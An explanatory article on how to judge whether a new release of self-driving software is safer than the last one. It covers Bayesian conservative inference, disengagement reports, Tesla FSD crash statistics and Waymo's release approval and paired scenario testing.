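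No fleet has driven close to 20 billion miles. With φ at 0.99, the requirement stays at zero until A has driven about 14 billion. A low φ causes trouble at a much lower mileage, because A's record then helps little. With φ at 0.8, a billion clean miles by A reduce the distance B must drive by only 27 million miles, and B still has to drive more than twice as far as A did to support the same claim.

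Zhao and colleagues argue that assessing B from scratch may be unwise because it throws away knowledge, although comparing the two results can be informative. They add that the comparison is uneven, because the assessment of A uses a strong direct belief that A met its goal, while the assessment of B uses only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. Salako and colleagues restored the direct belief about B and found another limit, which is that the exact value of φ makes no difference to the result if φ is lower than θ.

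### A change of season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies all three statements to the example of a car that drives in one city through autumn and winter, and then through spring and summer. The paper counts scenarios, which are sequences of traffic scenes, instead of miles. The target is at most one failure per 1,000 scenarios (p = 10⁻³), the goal is one per 10,000 (ε = 10⁻⁴), and θ is 0.8. The paper sets φ at 0.9 because adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones.

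They report that, with 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season, adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. Adding more old scenarios raises confidence by less and less.

These confidence figures appear too high for a worst case. Consider a prior with four possibilities:

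- The failure probability is 10⁻⁴ in both seasons (probability 0.7).
- It is just above 10⁻³ in both seasons (0.1).
- It is zero in the old season and just above 10⁻³ in the new one (0.1).
- The car always fails in the old season, but its failure probability is 10⁻⁴ in the new one (0.1).

This prior satisfies all three statements, and Salako and colleagues had already identified it as the worst for assumptions of this form. With 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios it gives a confidence of 0.847, so the lowest value cannot be 0.899. The worst case without old scenarios is 0.827, so the old season's evidence still raises the worst-case confidence, but by about two percentage points instead of more than five.

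The example also models only a change of season, with the software unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A change of season is easier to assess because weather records and traffic counts show how the conditions differ, while an assessor has no comparable statistics on how retraining has changed a network. Even for the season, getting from "fewer adverse scenarios" to a φ of exactly 0.9 requires judgement.

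### Improvement however safe the old version was

The perverse effect of A's record depends on how the assessor states the "no worse" belief. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) distinguishes two situations. In one, B is a replacement that a different team built with better methods. History may show that systems built this way are usually safer, but this is a claim about systems in general. A may have been an unusually good product of the old methods, and B would then have to be safer to be no worse than A.

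Now suppose B is A with an independent safety monitor added, which can stop the car. If the monitor does no harm, B can fail only where A would also have failed, so B is no worse than A, however safe A is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement" and require P(y ≤ x) to equal φ within every range of possible values of x. Even if A is almost perfect, the probability that B is worse is then only 1 − φ.

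Under this assumption, as A's clean record grows, the worst-case confidence in B approaches:

φ(1 − ε)^m / [φ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^m]

This is the formula for a single version, with φ in place of θ. Unlimited evidence about A therefore lets an assessor replace confidence that the developers met their goal with confidence that the update did no harm. Before B has driven at all, confidence in it can be at most φ. If φ is 0.99, B could meet a 95% confidence requirement immediately. If φ is 0.9, it would need 69 million miles, the same number as a new car whose developers were 90% sure of meeting the goal.

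The method is therefore useful only if φ is higher than θ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect this to be true often, because adding a safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, while machine-learning systems quite commonly fail more often than their developers would like. They proved the result only for the limit of a very long record and left shorter records to later work.

### Where φ could come from

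Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar changes, under similar approval processes, have made a system less reliable in the past. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse, but 0.5 is far too low to be useful here.

A company that releases software every six weeks makes about nine updates a year. To be 95% confident from history alone that fewer than 1 in 100 updates is harmful, it would need about 300 harmless updates in a row, which would take more than 30 years. It would also have to know that none of them was harmful, which requires the same comparisons between releases that take too many miles. An improving trend, such as one fitted by a reliability-growth model, is not enough either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make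 it worse, and that extrapolating the trend won't reveal a problem with the latest update until something fails.

For a retrained network, φ would therefore have to rest mainly on evidence gathered before release. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated testing in simulators, libraries of regression tests, and training methods with safety constraints. Each of these could support a higher φ, but nobody has shown how to turn test results into a value such as 0.99.

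The purpose of an update matters too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a company may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which gives no reason to think that it has become safer. The φ justified for a release that adds a second check for pedestrians does not apply to a release that makes pick-ups faster.

An update that makes the driving software safer can make the car more dangerous. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in simulation in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect imminent collisions and brake. They saved the network at several stages of its training and ran each saved version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before a crash, to measure what share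 of each version's crashes it could prevent.

They found that further training could make the monitor less effective, and that the car as a whole could become less safe even as its network became safer. Suppose the old network would crash once every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 90% of those crashes. The car then crashes once every 10,000 kilometres. Now suppose that further training halves the network's crashes. It removes many that the monitor could have prevented but introduces a few that it cannot, so the monitor prevents only 70% of the new network's crashes. The car then crashes about once every 6,700 kilometres, a 50% increase in its crash rate. The network and monitor were primitive, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in commercial systems. But it undermines the argument that a car must be safer after retraining because its network drives better on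 its own and its monitor has not changed.

The belief that a new environment is no harder can be wrong in the same way. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform (the unit that senses a rocket's motion) of Ariane 4, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. The new rocket turned out to demand more of that unit, and its first flight failed in 1996.

### After a failure

The two-version results apply only if neither version has failed. A large fleet has already had crashes, so the results could apply only to kinds of event it has not yet had.

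Zhao and colleagues also calculated how a failure changes the mileage a single version needs. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles that support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers, and then causes a death. By their formula, supporting that claim again requires a total of about 1.6 billion miles with no further deaths, which would take almost eight years at 200 million miles a year.

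The requirement rises so sharply because a death changes the worst prior. When there have been no deaths, the most pessimistic assumption about a good car is that it only just meets the goal. After a death, it is that a good car would be almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the limit that Zhao and colleagues set to allow for hardware failures such as a burst tyre. The death is then very strong evidence that this car is not a good one. With 43 deaths, showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the conventional method. Zhao and colleagues argue that this difference serves public safety, because other methods can include unintended optimistic assumptions.

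A company would probably change the software after a death. Salako and colleagues say that developers of critical systems usually fix a fault and assess the repaired system from scratch. They warn that even this can be too optimistic, because a fault in A may be evidence that the process that produced both versions is weaker than the assessor thought, in which case θ for B should also fall. They leave to future work the case in which A has failed and B has not, although this is the usual case after a software recall.

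### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Few engineers believe that an excellent old release makes a poor new one more likely. Salako and colleagues agree that readers will "rightly object" to this belief, but answer that nothing in the stated assumptions excludes it. If a worst case looks absurd, the assessor may have left out something that the evidence supports, or may have mistranslated the evidence into symbols. Adding a belief in unconditional improvement, for example, removes the absurdity. Sometimes, though, the prior behind the worst case is an extreme member of a family of plausible ones, and the assessor can't discard it just because the conclusion is unwelcome. Salako and colleagues also call it unethical to pick whichever assumption gives the most favourable answer.

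Littlewood and colleagues concede that their estimates may sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case, and suggest using them to check other methods. If B passes under a less conservative method, an assessor can work out how high φ would have to be for B to pass under the conservative one too, and then ask whether that value is defensible. This is probably the most practical use of the estimates for driving software at present, because nobody has to know φ in advance.

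The method can also be too optimistic. It treats miles as independent, but a fleet that passes the same junction a thousand times has not faced a thousand unrelated tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to cases where the assessor doubts this assumption. The worst prior also depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues showed that using the worst prior for one question to answer another produces overly optimistic answers. A company deciding on a release may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next few months without a failure. Salako and Muhammad derived the worst case for that question in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

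Even with all this, how confident we can be after safe driving still depends heavily on how confident we were before it. Strigini acknowledged this in the mailing-list discussion that Chambers joined, and also that strong claims remain hard to prove.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes using a new system before confidence in its safety is high, but limiting how much it drives so that the risk of an accident stays acceptable. The operator expands its use as safe operation accumulates. For an update, this could mean installing B in a few cars while the rest of the fleet keeps A, so that fewer people are exposed if B is much worse. But deaths are so rare that the early stages provide little evidence about them.

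## Counting human takeovers: California's disengagement reports and Tesla's supervised fleet

Deaths are too rare to provide much evidence about a single software release, but the person supervising a test car may take over every few thousand miles. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during supervised operation. Some disengagements prevent a crash, so a falling count ought to mean that the software is improving. For about ten years, California's disengagement reports were the closest thing the public had to a learning curve for automated driving.

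### California's yearly reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing on public roads to report their automated miles and disengagements every year. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a takeover counted if the technology had failed or safe operation required it. Taking over to park for lunch did not count. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argue that this definition was too imprecise to produce uniform or complete reports. A test driver who brakes because the car seems slow to react can't know whether it was about to brake anyway, and each company had to decide for itself whether to count such cases.

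Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. Waymo's filings, which cover only its test driving in California, show why the number was both attractive and hard to interpret. The first period lasted 14 months. The last column comes from a curve explained below.

| Period ending in November | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements predicted by the curve |
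|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 | (used for the fit) |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,100 | (used for the fit) |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 | (used for the fit) |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 114 | 11,200 | 139 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,200 | 114 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 | 41 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | 8,000 | 128 |

### Fitting a learning curve

Reliability-growth models describe software that engineers repair as they test it. Each fault causes failures now and then. When one shows up, the engineers try to fix it, and the next failure should take longer to arrive. One of the simplest models, the Duane model, uses a power law for the total number of failures N after t miles:

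N(t) = a t^b

The failure rate at that point is the slope of the curve:

λ(t) = a b t^(b−1)

As the miles add up, the rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1.

Waymo had 341 disengagements after 424,000 miles and 528 after 1,413,000. A curve through those two points has b = ln(528/341) / ln(1,413/424), or about 0.36, which means that the disengagement rate falls by about 36% each time the total mileage doubles. Extending the curve gives the predictions in the table, which are somewhat too high for 2018, nearly right for 2019 and twice the reported number for 2020. In 2021, Waymo reported more than twice as many disengagements as the curve predicts. It greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco that year, so harder streets, which the model doesn't account for, are a likelier explanation than a sudden decline in the software.

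Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, fitted two well-known growth models to Californian data on two companies' systems. The Musa-Okumoto model, one of the two, estimated the current disengagement rate well and predicted later rates reasonably well. Min, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability analysis of artificial intelligence systems using recurrent events data from autonomous vehicles*, analysed four companies' disengagements with standard growth models and a more flexible curve. A flexible curve can follow a rise like Waymo's in 2021, but it is little help in predicting later rates.

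In their 2019 paper on road testing, Zhao and colleagues tested such forecasts more severely. They took 51 months of Waymo's reports, a period in which the company kept updating its software, and applied eight growth models. After each disengagement, they used only the data up to that point to predict the distance to the next one, then compared the prediction with what happened. (Waymo reported monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random within its miles, and repeated this to see how much it affected the results.)

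If a model is well calibrated, the next disengagement should come before the predicted median about half the time, and before the predicted 10% point about a tenth of the time. Most of the models failed this check. The Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes a finite number of faults, was too optimistic, and two others were too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated, as Merkel also found. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated every model, using its past errors to correct its later predictions. This greatly reduced the bias of most models, though it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic.

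Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. That fits the table's 2018 average of 11,200 miles, because a few very long gaps pull the average above the median. For events that occur randomly at a constant rate, the median is 69% of the average.

Zhao and colleagues recommend these models for planning tests, where a manager needs a rough estimate of next month's takeovers. They reject using the models to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest release may not follow the earlier trend.

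### Fewer takeovers without safer driving

Testing in San Francisco may have lowered Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2021. A company could likewise raise its own figure, without changing any software, by moving its test cars to quiet suburbs.

Drivers also take over when no crash is imminent. Chen and Shladover cite a study by Song and others, which concluded that 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If a company with that proportion trained its drivers to avoid the other 32%, its miles per disengagement would rise by 47%. The company could report the same improvement by classifying those takeovers as unnecessary.

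The supervisor's attention is a more dangerous influence. Zhao and colleagues expect that better software will probably make drivers worse at taking over when needed, because they trust the car more and watch the traffic less closely. Suppose an old release makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the test driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. A new release makes one such error every 5,000 miles, but the driver has got used to uneventful trips and catches only 90%. Miles per disengagement rise from about 1,010 to 5,560, but the car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar effect with their simulated safety monitor.

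In this example, the number of dangerous software errors is the sum of takeovers and crashes. A company that counts only takeovers leaves out the errors that drivers miss. If it counts only crashes, a bad release can look safe because alert drivers catch its errors.

Chen and Shladover compared crashes on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. Supervised test cars crashed almost as often per million miles as Uber drivers. The software and its trained supervisors together may have been about as safe as an ordinary ride-hailing driver, but the comparison doesn't show how often the software would have crashed alone. Chen and Shladover also thought the samples were too small to settle whether the automated systems were safer than people. The disengagement reports can't be used to assess later releases either, because once a company began commercial service, the DMV required only crash reports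 from it, and the companies stopped reporting disengagements and mileage.

### What California requires now

In February 2026, the California DMV released disengagement reports covering more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). Two months later, the state adopted rules that replace disengagements with other measures (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

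California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely connected with safety. The old regulation's definition of a disengagement was narrower than the department's description, covering only failures and takeovers required for safety. Given this mismatch, it is unsurprising that companies also differed on what to count.

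California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects the driving task. Such a failure is a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, even if it only degrades performance. Each month, companies must report their test miles and the time, location and cause of each of these takeovers. They must include takeovers even when a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover. These duties start 120 days after the rules take effect.

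The simulation clause removes one way to shrink the count, but companies may disagree about what counts as a "malfunction". A camera that goes dark plainly does, but it is less clear whether the term covers a network that misjudges a cyclist's speed while every part works as designed. These misjudgments are the errors that retraining is most likely to add or remove. However companies read the term, joining the new counts to the old series would be a mistake, because a change of definition could look like a change in the software.

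The rules also require monthly reports of hard braking during tests, with or without a driver aboard. An event counts if the ADS slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. This measure does not depend on a supervisor's judgement. But the failure, mileage and braking reports need not include the software version, and without it outsiders cannot use the monthly reports to compare releases. The DMV can ask for the version when it looks into an incident.

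### Tesla's published figures

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and navigates on highways and city streets. It is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, because a driver must supervise it. Electrek (2026) reported that cars using FSD were covering about 29 million miles a day by late April 2026. At that rate, they would drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than ten days.

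Tesla publishes collision rates instead of disengagements. Early in 2026, Teslarati (2026) reported that over the latest 12 months in North America, Teslas had one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, and one every 2.2 million miles when people drove them with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported 830 major collisions with FSD, and a US average of one every 660,000 miles. With 830 collisions, chance alone makes the FSD rate uncertain by only about 7% either way, and the dispute is about what these figures compare.

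The comparison that makes FSD look eight times safer than the US average has faults, which US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployments but took the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation found the published statistics overstated FSD's safety by a factor of three. Dividing eight by three gives about 2.7, close to FSD's 2.4-fold advantage over manually driven Teslas.

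Tesla defends its use of the tow-away data as the federal source closest in severity to its own major collisions. It acknowledges that the estimate requires assumptions, and some of these are large. The federal data have no suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla estimated one from its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and valid one, since the same equipment records both groups, and says the US average only reinforces the result.

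The senators also objected to Tesla's time window. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. The window could also distort a comparison between releases if one prompts drivers to take over earlier. Severe crashes can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order and Tesla redacts the details of its crash reports.

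The definition of a crash matters even more. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. Tesla counts an impact as a minor collision if it nearly set off the car's restraints, such as airbags. A low-speed scrape might be in the Austin count but not in Tesla's figure for the average driver, so the ratio between the two is a poor measure of relative safety.

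Reuters also interviewed former data labellers, who had marked up videos to train the system. Seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them, Carrier Management (2026) reported. They had watched it fail, and Tesla's labelling work included reviewing near misses. Their accounts are good evidence that certain failures happen, but people who review failures don't see the uneventful miles needed to estimate how often failures happen.

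### Separating the software from the roads and the driver

Tesla gives more detail in *Article 39*, its case to European regulators for exempting FSD from parts of UN Regulation No. 171. Without the exemption, owners in Europe could not use FSD in its present form. The document breaks down major collisions in North America by type of road for cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, using figures from January to October of each year. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential.

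| Road type | FSD, 2024 (collisions per million miles) | FSD, 2025 | Manual with active safety, 2025 | FSD rate in 2025 divided by 2024 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.79 to 1.75 |
| Arterial | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.29 to 1.23 |
| Urban collector | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Local access | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.32 to 1.04 |

FSD had a lower rate than manual driving on every type of road in 2025. But 63% of its miles were on highways, where collisions are rarest, compared with 46% for manual driving. Taking all roads together, the manually driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile. If FSD had kept its rate on each type of road but driven the same mix as the manual drivers, the ratio would have been 1.9. (In July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, also put the advantage over manual driving at about two,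 according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, without publishing the data.)

Weather, time of day, traffic density and the difficulty of the situation may also affect when drivers choose to use FSD, as road type does. Tesla acknowledges this and says it cannot adjust these figures for those factors. If drivers turn FSD off in snow, for example, the miles driven in snow and any crashes on them count as manual driving. Tesla describes its results as associations, not causal estimates.

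Even perfectly adjusted figures would still reflect the driver's contribution as well as the software's. Tesla argues that FSD should not be judged only by how it carries out manoeuvres, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over. This is a fair defence of a product that people may use only under supervision, and buyers have good reason to care about the combined result. But the combined result is much less useful for predicting what a release would do with nobody watching, or for finding out whether the software or the supervision has changed. Waymo's driverless crash record does not have this problem, because nobody in the car can take over.

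The best evidence that Tesla's software itself improved is that disengagements became less frequent while collision rates fell on all roads except highways. If drivers had only become less vigilant, they would have taken over less often, but their cars should have crashed more. If both rates fall on the same roads, the software is probably making fewer dangerous errors. This evidence is not conclusive, because drivers also take over for convenience and the type of trip may have changed. A general improvement in traffic safety is an unlikely explanation, because the collision rate of manually driven Teslas with active safety barely changed.

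The tests in Europe add little to this. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and had no collisions that Tesla attributes to FSD's performance. At the North American rate of about 0.8 major and minor collisions per million miles, a fleet would have a 53% chance of driving that far without any collision. Tesla's engineers may also supervise more carefully than customers do.

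### What a single release contributed

Tesla's figures are by quarter, and a quarter can include several releases. Version 13 arrived at the end of 2024, and Tesla credits it with the growth in FSD's share of driving away from highways. Urban collectors were the only type of road with a statistically significant improvement between 2024 and 2025. Their major collision rate was 0.92 per million miles in the first half of 2024, 0.50 from July to October 2024, and 0.38 from January to October 2025. The larger drop came before version 13, and the later one is uncertain, since the 2025 rate could be anywhere from half the July to October rate to 19% above it. The comparison between years combines both drops, so it cannot show how much version 13 improved safety.

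The people supervising also changed. The mileage in these figures grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025, and Teslarati mentions free trials as one reason for the wider growth in FSD driving. New users may watch the road more anxiously than experienced ones, or may not yet recognise the situations where FSD goes wrong. Either difference could change the collision rate in the same months as a new software release.

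Tesla could make much better use of its data. At 29 million miles a day and one major collision every 5.3 million miles, FSD would have about 5.5 major collisions a day. The non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.25 needs about 248 major collisions per release. If Tesla assigned the old and new releases to cars at random and ran them side by side, it would reach that number for both in about three months. Random assignment would also balance the roads, weather and drivers' habits between the two groups. The test would still measure supervised driving, and one based on deaths would take far longer, but few other companies have enough miles to run such a test.

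Some owners volunteer records of their drives to a website called the FSD Community Tracker, which reports the miles between critical disengagements for each release, a breakdown that the official figures lack. But the volunteers are not a random sample of owners. Some are enthusiasts who seek out difficult routes to test a new release, while others repeat a commute that they know it handles well. Volunteers also decide for themselves which takeovers were critical, and those who expect a release to be good may wait longer before intervening. The first people to receive a release may also differ from those who get it a month later.

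There may also be little data for each release. If volunteers drove 2,000 miles on a new release and had five critical disengagements, the estimate would be one every 400 miles, but the 95% interval would run from about 170 to 1,230 miles. A release twice as good as the last would be hard to distinguish from one that was no better. Owners' reports are more useful for spotting a sudden, obvious regression, such as the one that led Tesla to withdraw a release in October 2021, but they can reveal it only after the software is on the road.

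## Testing a new release before it goes on the road

To find regressions before owners do, a company can test a candidate release (a version it is considering for the fleet) in simulation, on a closed track, and on public roads with test drivers. Simulation also puts the old and new software in exactly the same situation, which never happens in real traffic. Several Waymo papers describe how the company uses such tests.

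### Who approves a Waymo release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) explains how the company decides whether a new version of its driving system is ready. Waymo judges the software on how well it avoids crashes, completes trips and obeys traffic rules. Scenario tests put the software into chosen situations, while simulated deployments estimate how a release would perform if it drove an area with nobody at the wheel. For these deployments, engineers either replay old recordings with the new software in control, or send the new software out with test drivers and simulate only what would have happened after each takeover. Replays cover far more miles, but the road tests are more credible because the software actually drove most of the way.

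*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo now uses. Some cover driving, such as predicted collisions, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that block traffic. Others cover whether staff have finished necessary work, such as analysing hazards and resolving known risks. For predicted collisions, analysts combine real and simulated collisions and near collisions into rates per million miles at each severity level. They compare these rates with a human benchmark and with earlier releases' rates.

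Each testing method has an owner, who writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, then decides whether to release the candidate. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

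The board can approve a release with conditions. It can rule out driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's miles, allow more of them in one city than another, and require the release to be installed in stages. These limits reduce the harm if the tests were wrong, much like the gradual expansion that Bishop and colleagues proposed.

Some of the evidence comes from earlier releases that Waymo considers still relevant. Waymo uses expert judgement to decide how much to rely on this evidence, which can depend on how much the system has changed. This is the same problem as choosing φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

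Waymo does not publish most of what an outsider would need to check a release decision. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, and in 2020 Waymo called its specific collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary. No formula combines the twelve results. One failed indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. An outsider therefore can't tell how much worse than its predecessor a release could be in one respect and still be approved. The people who write and review the safety case do not run the tests, but they work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

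### How other companies decide

When Waymo published its criteria, it said the industry had no consensus on how to show that a system was ready. Interviews published in July 2026 suggest this is still true. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries.

The interviewees said they checked whether results met requirements and looked at collision rates, success rates and the share of relevant scenarios tested. Some also waited until the system had driven enough miles without unexpected behaviour. One described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target, but another said it was hard to know how many miles were enough. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when the results were inconclusive. How much companies tested also depended on time and equipment,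 and teams sometimes had to accept known limitations.

None of the nine interviewees described a generally effective way to define "safe enough". Song and colleagues recruited seven of them through existing contacts and did not inspect any company's tests, so the interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are. Waymo's reliance on judgement seems ordinary compared with what the interviewees described.

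### Comparing a release with an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's methods in more detail. The method tests how the system responds to emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Engineers stage many of these events on a closed track, record what the car's sensors detect, and use the recordings to build simulations for testing later releases. They create the most dangerous scenarios entirely by computer.

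The benchmark is a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Its reaction times come from data on human drivers, but Waymo makes them faster in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists. For each scenario, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. No real driver performs this well all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the simulated driver removed 84% of the serious-injury risk when it drove the car that had to respond to someone else's mistake.

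The candidate for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix went through more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across its path. To pass, it had to do at least as well as the model in each group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It also had to do so for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. It passed all the tests.

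The standard is the attentive driver, so a release can pass even if it is worse than its predecessor. Kusano and colleagues found that in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, the candidate had more simulated collisions than the previous release. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the candidate braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the candidate's behavior more cautious and made no change, because it still met the standard.

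That explanation is plausible. A car that slows down may still be in the pedestrian's path when a faster car would have gone past, yet most people would prefer the car that slows down. But harder braking can also cause a crash with a car behind, and this test does not estimate the risk of later collisions with road users outside the original conflict. Waymo would have to look for that risk in its simulated deployments, which model how other road users respond.

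### Running both releases through the same scenarios

Suppose a company runs its old and new releases through the same 10,000 scenarios. The new release passes 50 that the old one failed, and fails 30 that the old one passed. In the other 9,920, the result is the same for both. If the releases were equally good, each of the 80 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is the difference between gains and losses, divided by the square root of their sum:

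z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 20/√80 ≈ 2.24

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the new release is significantly better on this kind of scenario.

Testing the releases on different scenarios would require far more data. Suppose the old release failed 500 of the 10,000 scenarios, so the new one failed 480. If each release had instead been tested on its own random set of 10,000, the same failure rates would give a z of only about 0.65. The company would need about 116,000 scenarios per release to reach a z of 2.24, because one release might get a harder set by luck, which can't happen when both face the same scenarios.

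A paired test can be small. In Li and colleagues' 56-scene experiment, full retraining led to 4 gains and 19 losses. This gives a z of −3.1, so the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gentler method led to 5 gains and 9 losses, for a z of −1.1, so its decline could easily be due to chance.

Kusano and colleagues keep a fixed set of scenarios partly to compare releases. Other methods search for new scenarios in which the software under test is likely to fail. These methods are better at finding unknown problems, but they may test each release on different scenarios.

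The paired calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, but engineers create many variations of one event by changing a speed or a starting position. If the 50 gains were ten variations each of five events, and the 30 losses were ten variations each of three events, the evidence would be closer to five gains against three losses, and z would be about 0.7.

The simulator also adds some randomness. Kusano and colleagues ran the same software about ten times, and a group's collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a difference of five or six collisions between releases could appear without any change to the software. Running each release several times would help separate such differences from real ones.

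Test results can also become less reliable when engineers reuse a fixed set of scenarios. Waymo's engineers can run these tests on individual changes before they choose a candidate, which helps them catch mistakes early. But if they keep the changes that score well, the software may improve more on the tests than on the road. A company could reduce this problem by reserving some scenarios for the final comparison.

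### When a better average hides greater danger

The paired test counts every scenario equally, but some situations happen more often and some failures do more harm. In this invented example, all 50 gains and 28 of the 30 losses involve low-speed scrapes, while the other two losses involve pedestrians on fast roads.

| Scenarios | Number | Times each occurs per billion miles | Chance of serious injury if the release fails | Change in serious injuries per billion miles |
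|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly passed, low speed | 50 | 10 | 1% | −5.0 |
| Newly failed, low speed | 28 | 10 | 1% | +2.8 |
| Newly failed, pedestrians on fast roads | 2 | 20 | 20% | +8.0 |
| Total | 80 | | | +5.8 |

The new release passes 20 more scenarios than the old one, but would cause about six more serious injuries per billion miles. Which release is safer depends heavily on how often the two pedestrian situations occur. If each happened twice per billion miles instead of 20 times, the new release would cause 1.4 fewer serious injuries per billion miles than the old one. Nobody can estimate such rare frequencies precisely, so a weighted total can look more exact than it is.

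*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a two-stage test. A system fails immediately if it breaks certain fixed rules. If it passes that stage, it is assessed on how likely and how severe its other failures are. Waymo also uses more than one approach. Its collision-avoidance test does not weight scenarios by frequency, but a system must pass in every group, so gains with vehicles cannot cancel losses with pedestrians. Waymo also predicts collision rates, which take frequency into account.

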